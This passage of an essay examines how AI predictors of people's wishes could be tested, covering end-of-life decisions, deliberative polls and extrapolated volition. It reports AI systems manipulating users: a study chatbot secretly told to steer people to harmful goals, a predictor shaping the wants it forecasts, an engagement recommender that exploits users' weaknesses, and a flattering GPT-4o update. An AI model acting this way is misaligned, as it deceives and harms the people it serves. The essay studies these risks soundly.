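Records can also be more misleading for some groups than for others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A system trained on these orders could not distinguish patients who want resuscitation from those who don't trust the hospital enough to refuse it.

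Asking people about imaginary illnesses avoids the problem with records, but healthy people may misjudge what they would want if they were ill. Critics of the P4 make this point, and Earp and colleagues reply that advance directives have the same weakness. That is a fair reply when the P4 is being compared with directives, but it doesn't make people's answers any more valid. If Ruth was wrong about how she would feel after a stroke, a predictor tested against her answers would score better by repeating her mistake. Some evidence does come from people who are already seriously ill. In a study that *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites, a majority of such patients rated needing a breathing tube to live as no better than death.

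The tests may also overstate how accurately relatives predict patients' wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real emergencies, when they are grieving, exhausted and trying to follow complicated medical facts.

### Checking a prediction when the patient can't answer

Earp and colleagues give four reasons why nobody can fully verify a prediction about someone like Ruth. She may have left no record of her view, she can't answer now, and she may die before she can. Even if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before the stroke, because the illness has changed her.

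*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes plans by a researcher, Ahmad, to test predictions of patients' wishes using data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. He hopes to develop systems that are right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as the surrogates in the 2006 review.

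Survivors can reveal only some of a system's mistakes. If doctors treat Ruth against her wishes, she may recover and tell them so, but if they wrongly let her die, she can't report the mistake. A hospital that adjusted its system whenever a patient complained would therefore gradually push it towards withholding treatment. Patients who recover well enough to answer questions also have more reason than most to be glad that doctors treated them.

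Earp and colleagues recommend comparing a P4 with surrogates on people who can still answer, using detailed imaginary scenarios. Where possible, they would add people who are close to losing the ability to decide. The P4 would use only information from before the illness. Researchers would then compare its predictions with what these patients said shortly before losing that ability and, for those who recovered, afterwards. This would bring the test much closer to the cases where a P4 is needed, though it would still miss patients who lost the ability to decide without warning.

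The review credits Ballantyne and Style with a more practical suggestion, which is to get the patient's corrections early. A P4 could draft Ruth's advance directive while she was well, and she could change whatever it got wrong. She would then have a directive she had approved, and researchers could measure the system's accuracy by counting her changes. As with the forecasts shown to Nadia, they should sometimes include a statement written for another patient, to check whether Ruth approves drafts too readily.

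Even these tests don't quite measure what a P4 is meant to do. Earp and colleagues don't want it to reproduce every decision a patient would make, because some decisions come from panic or weakness of will. They give the example of a patient who refused drugs through a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. They want the P4 to recommend treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which might include the drip. But if a patient says in a test that she would refuse a drip, and the P4 predicts that she would want one, the test counts this as an error, even though the prediction may fit her deeper values better than her answer does. Researchers could help her with the fear and then ask again, but Ruth's doctors can't do that.

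## Would success with present-day people justify trust in extrapolated preferences?

Some extrapolations are small enough to check. Researchers can forecast what someone will want after learning some facts, discussing an issue or living with it for a year, then ask that person once it has happened. Political scientists have long run experiments in which they inform people and measure how their views change, but they usually don't forecast anyone's answers first.

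### What changes after a weekend of discussion?

A deliberative poll asks a random sample of citizens for their views, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, then asks again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large one, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioning experts who disagreed with each other. They privately rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions but did not attend. The table shows some of the largest changes among the participants.

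| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

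The parties were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals, and their average positions moved closer together on 22 of them. The control group's answers hardly changed, so events in the news can't explain the shift. The direction would have been hard to guess, because opinions moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and some theories of group discussion predicted that the parties would move further apart.

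Most of the change did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined answers on the divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had returned to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. The long-term effect on policy views, measured against the control group, seems to have disappeared, although the two groups still voted differently.

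A system that forecasts what these people would want if they knew more could therefore aim for either their answers at the end of the weekend or their answers in July. The weekend answers were better informed if participants later forgot the facts and arguments, but the July answers may be closer to what they really think if the friendly atmosphere had swayed them. Fishkin and colleagues defend the earlier answers because participants gave them when the competing arguments were fresh. The surveys can't settle this, but researchers could remind participants of the main facts and ask again, which would restore some of the knowledge without the atmosphere.

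Facts alone may not change people's opinions much. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls tested information separately from discussion, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Fred needs one fact to switch boxes, but people's views on immigration may also depend on whom they talk to. Yudkowsky's description of CEV includes both knowing more and growing up further together. A predictor that forecasts the effect of new facts well could still be bad at forecasting how people influence each other.

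Talking to a chatbot has some of the same effects as a deliberative poll. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to one of six language models about either policy or travel. The policy conversations covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and average opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in those polls. The travel conversations had no such effect. But the polls had also brought people's opinions closer together. The policy conversations left opinions slightly more spread out than the travel conversations did, a difference that could be due to chance. If two reasonable ways of informing people lead to different results, there may be no single answer to what they would want with more knowledge.

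### Can a model forecast the change?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether language models could predict how people's beliefs change during a conversation. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to steer the person towards a helpful or harmful goal. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

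Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the models could partly predict who would change their mind and how. But people's ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would have been off by the same amount. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by an average of 14.3 points, and the worst by 16.6. Adding people's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

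The forecasts were better for harmful manipulation than for help. When the chatbot used personal information to pursue a harmful goal, GPT-4o's forecasts correlated at 0.54 with the actual changes. When the goal was helpful, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 across the four models. A system meant to predict what people would think after good advice needs to do well in the helpful case. All four models are now fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

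It is harder to forecast how people will respond to a discussion without seeing what they say in it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried this with six more recent models and a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from the records of real respondents. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

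| Stage | Real panel | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57.0% | 69.5% | 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 45.0% | 43.0% |

Someone who knew the real panel's first result and predicted no change would have missed the final result by 2.2 points. The closest of the six simulations missed it by 10 points, and all six ended with a majority against resuming. After the information stage, Qwen's simulated citizens came within about two points of the real panel, but only because their support had fallen by 28 points while the panel's had risen. Comparing only the later answers would have made this look like a near success.

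The test was difficult for the models because the simulations used only five facts about each person, such as age and political party, while the real discussion lasted three days and included experts. Jang and colleagues also had no later records for individuals, so they could compare only the overall results. But the models didn't lack general knowledge, since all six correctly identified which side the real panel had taken when the researchers asked them directly.

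Digital twins can also be wrong about who will change their mind. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a version of Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins, describes an experiment in which people considered the other side of an issue. People with more extreme attitudes changed them less, but the digital twins showed the opposite pattern.

Correctly predicting someone's new opinion may not be enough to predict what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the AI conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In one study, how much people felt they had learned correlated at 0.85 with changes in attitude but had no clear relationship with changes in behaviour. A predictor trained only on people's informed opinions could therefore be badly wrong about what they would choose when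 informed.

### Wants that nobody has had a chance to express

Suppose a future system passes these tests by correctly forecasting the effect of one new fact or discussion 95% of the time. If it makes ten such forecasts in a row, each building on the one before, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, its final forecast has a 60% chance of being right. After 50 forecasts, the chance is 8%. Errors may cancel out if people reach the same conclusion by many routes, but nobody can measure how often that happens when the extrapolations can't be checked.

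Long extrapolations also involve things that people have never chosen or discussed. De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalisation problem" for predicting someone's attitude to such things from limited evidence. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as their health, rather than from how they behave around scorpions.

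His solution is for AI systems to make the same kind of inference. He describes the value of an outcome o to a person as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on another outcome is how much o changes its expected value, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She believes that a vaccine would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, its value to her is

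(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6

If she wrongly believed that the vaccine would raise her risk to 15%, its value would be −5. A system that knew both her values and the correct risks could forecast that she would want the vaccine after learning the facts. Researchers could then test the forecast by telling her the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should act on what she wants now or on what she would want with accurate beliefs.

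His argument gives some reason to trust a system with unfamiliar disasters, since almost any disaster would destroy things people are known to value. But the scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone would give the same answer, so predicting it requires no knowledge of the individual. It also involves no trade-off between things the person cares about, and people's answers are least consistent when they face trade-offs. The formula can't supply r(o) for something entirely new, either. If a future technology could produce a kind of experience nobody has had, a system could work out its effect on people's health but not whether they would value the experience itself.

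In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding doubts that people's present preferences contain answers to such questions. He argues that a brain can't hold enough information to rank every situation that might arise. He asks how confidently anyone could use your present brain state to predict what you will want for dinner in 20 years, when some of the ingredients have yet to be invented. De Font-Reaulx has a good reply to part of this argument, which is that a few general values can settle a huge number of cases. Someone who wants to stay alive doesn't need a separate preference about every poison that chemists might invent.

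Vinding's stronger argument is that people's views can change easily. He says a modest number of new arguments moved him from classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. A forecaster who knew everything about his earlier views might not have predicted this. This is only one man's experience, and most people don't change their moral theory after reading a few arguments. But if small differences in what someone reads can reverse their view of a question this basic, we should have very little confidence in a forecast of what they would think after centuries of reading.

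### Does the order of arguments matter?

Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer from a remote island who has to learn enough to design a safe AI. The education would take years, and Yudkowsky concedes that different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs.

One reason is that an argument can change how someone responds to the next. Suppose one book persuades people to trust the customs they grew up with, and another persuades them to question every custom. If anyone convinced by one book dismisses the other, their final view depends on which they read first. Order had a similar effect in the noise experiment by Ariely and colleagues, where people who considered the same three amounts of money in opposite orders ended up asking for different prices. Ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and a system that extrapolates a person's views has to choose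 among them.

A defender of extrapolation can reply that the system should try many orders and act only where the results agree. This fits Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI should leave options open where a person's volition is unpredictable. Researchers can test this on a small scale by randomly assigning people to different orders and having a system forecast each group's answers. If the order changes the forecasts but not people's answers, or the reverse, the system's model of how these people change their minds is wrong.

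However, agreement between simulations is weaker evidence than it seems. In another part of their study, Jang and colleagues simulated debates that began with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of seven questions, all three ended in nearly the same place, which looks like the agreement that CEV is meant to find. But the evenly split debates ended with much the same result when the simulated citizens couldn't see each other's arguments. They also tended to end on the side that most simulated citizens had chosen when first surveyed, although these initial answers often differed greatly from real Koreans' answers. The agreement may therefore reflect the model's own leanings, in which case finding it across more orders wouldn't make it better evidence of what people would want.

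### Could there be an ideal adviser?

In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised deeper objections to theories that define what is good for someone as what a fully informed version of them, called an ideal adviser, would want. Suppose Nadia's ideal adviser has to compare every life that Nadia could lead.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the adviser needs to know what each of these lives is like to live, and that descriptions would not be enough. Living them one after another would not work either, because the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. For example, someone who remembers living in ten big cities can't find out what life is like for a contented villager who has never known anywhere else. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end,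 but Sobel sees no guarantee that she could then compare the lives fairly.

The best reply is that Nadia, who has a job in one city and an offer in another, doesn't need an adviser who has lived every life. Knowing more about both options would help her even if she never knew everything. This reply works well for decisions like hers, but less well for a system that is supposed to choose humanity's future, because the options would include many ways of life that nobody has compared.

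Sobel also worries that an adviser with vastly greater abilities might see Nadia's life the way the adviser would see her own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Nadia would be better off dead. One reply, based on the work of the philosopher Peter Railton, is to ask what the adviser would want if she were about to become the ordinary Nadia again. That should make her more sympathetic, but she still might not find Nadia's life worth living.

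Yudkowsky adds a useful safeguard, which is that distance should weaken a recommendation to act much faster than it weakens a warning not to. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. A recommendation to end Nadia's life would need far stronger support than an 80% prediction of this kind. The safeguard is less useful if doing nothing is also dangerous, since a mistaken warning could then prevent something that people badly need.

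In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati questions the adviser's authority. People need different personalities to appreciate different lives. A shy person may never understand what is good about a life of parties, nor an outgoing person what is good about solitude. An adviser who could appreciate both might be so unlike Nadia that the adviser's opinion has no special claim to settle what is good for her.

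One possible reply is to change Nadia only in ways she would approve of, which is part of what Yudkowsky means by the people "we wished we were". If she wants to be more patient, the views of a more patient Nadia have some authority for her. But over a long series of changes, each version of Nadia could approve of the next and the first could still be horrified by the hundredth. So even if a system correctly predicted every approval, that would not show that the present Nadia should accept the final result.

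### How a search finds a predictor's mistakes

A predictor that is nearly always right can still give bad advice if a system uses it to search many options. Suppose a system considers 10,000 plans for Nadia's life, of which 10 are superb. The predictor recognises all 10, but it also wrongly rates 1% of the others as superb, which adds about 100. If the system picks one of these 110 plans at random, the chance that the plan is truly superb is 10/110, or about 9%.

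Yet if researchers tested the same predictor on randomly chosen plans, it would be right about 99% of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the number of plans and the error rate. Each case has 10 superb plans, and the predictor recognises all of them.

| Plans searched | Other plans wrongly rated superb | Chance that the chosen plan is superb |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1% |
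| 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 91% |

Searching more widely makes the choice worse if it adds more mistakes than superb plans. Decision analysts call a related problem the optimiser's curse. The option with the highest estimated value usually turns out worse than estimated, because an error in its favour helped it come first.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes the predictor makes. If the wrongly rated plans are good but not the best, Nadia loses little. But the predictor might have learned to give its highest rating to anything that flatters her, just as a preference model may score congratulations above a warning about a failing restaurant. The search would then find the plans that flatter her most.

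A second predictor could check the top-rated plans. If it also makes mistakes 1% of the time, independently of the first, only about one of the 100 bad plans would get past both, and the chance of choosing a superb plan would rise to 91%. But two models trained on the same people's ratings are likely to share many mistakes, in which case the second check would add little.

Developers should therefore test a predictor on the options it rates most highly, as well as on random ones. In the first case above, this test would show that about 18 of every 20 top-rated plans were not superb. Researchers can run it on meals, holidays or, given more time, jobs, by letting people try some of the top-rated options. They can't run it on a plan that Nadia would appreciate only after a century of reflection. So a high score on questions about the present can't show how a predictor would perform when a powerful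 system searches distant futures for the options the predictor rates highest.

### Predictions that change what people want

Outside a test, a system that helps people has to act on its predictions, and its actions can make the predictions come true. Suppose Nadia has an even chance of wanting the job in the other city. An assistant predicts that she will want it and starts showing her cheerful articles about the city, which raises the chance to 80%. The prediction is now more likely to be correct, although the assistant has no new information about her.

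The assistant might do this without planning to deceive Nadia. If its developers reward it for accurate predictions, training will favour whatever makes people easier to predict. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) cites earlier research showing that systems which learn their goals while pursuing them can have an incentive to manipulate what they learn. For example, a system that has not yet learned whether Nadia wants a cheap holiday or an expensive one could make its job easier by persuading her to want the cheap one.

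Gorman and Armstrong also warn that learning what people want usually involves learning about their irrationalities, which a system can exploit. They simulated a website that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. The chance that the user does so is

exp(−D² − E²)

where D is how far the video is from what the user enjoys, and E is how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from the ones that work best on that user. The value of watching it is 10 − 100D², compared with 0 for doing something else. Two invented videos show how these can conflict.

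| | D² | E² | Chance of watching to the end | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A video the user would enjoy | 0.05 | 0.80 | 43% | 5 |
| A video with effective tricks | 0.15 | 0.05 | 82% | −5 |

A website designed to get people to finish videos would recommend the second. In the simulation, a system with complete knowledge of its users got them to finish about 77% of its recommendations, but left them worse off by an average of 2.4. When a system always chose the video users would most enjoy, they finished only about 46% of its recommendations but were better off by about 3.

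Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that systems should learn values directly. Their simulation supports this only in part, because they assumed in it that tricks are worth nothing to the user. The system that began by knowing only users' preferences also harmed them, and the harm grew as it learned which tricks worked. The website's goal caused more of the harm than its knowledge did. But the model shows why accurate predictions of behaviour are not evidence that a system will help its users. The system with complete knowledge predicted their behaviour best and still left them worse off.

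To predict what Fred would want if he weren't mistaken, a system that predicts volitions has to work out which of his choices are mistakes, so developers would find it difficult to keep knowledge of people's mistakes from it. They can at least check whether the system is creating the wants it predicts. They could have it forecast what people will want after learning about an issue, then let an independent organisation teach half of them while the system teaches the rest. If the forecasts are much more accurate for the people the system taught, it may be predicting its own influence.

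### How much is a pass worth?

The argument for requiring success with present-day people is that long extrapolations are made up of short ones, so a system that fails at the short ones has no obvious way to succeed at the long ones.

The case against treating a pass as sufficient depends on how many bad systems would also pass. Suppose that, before any test, there is a 20% chance that a system can extrapolate well over long distances. Good systems pass a test on present-day people 95% of the time, and bad ones pass 60% of the time because the questions are fairly easy. If the system passes, the chance that it is good rises only to

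(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%

If a system fails the test, the chance that it is good at long extrapolations falls to about 3%. Passing a harder test that only 10% of bad systems pass would raise the chance to 70%. Developers can make tests harder by asking about informed choices, different orders of arguments and the options that a predictor rates most highly. But the 10% would have to be a guess, because nobody can identify the systems that are bad at long extrapolations without knowing the correct answers.

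A pass could also do harm if people think it means more than it does. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o partly because users in a trial seemed to like it. A company could announce that its system predicts people's wants with 90% accuracy, and a government might then use it for kinds of decisions nobody had tested it on. Passing would also suggest that the system can predict a good deal about how people change their minds, which would be useful for manipulating them, so in this respect a system that passes may be more dangerous than one that fails.

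These are reasons to limit what a system may do after passing the test, but not to abandon the test. Without it, people might trust a persuasive system on even less evidence. Regulators could approve predictors separately for different uses, just as pilots need separate approval to fly different kinds of aircraft. A system that reliably predicts what people want after learning a missing fact might be allowed to point out such facts and suggest a different choice, but it would not be allowed to overrule people based on what they might think in a hundred years.
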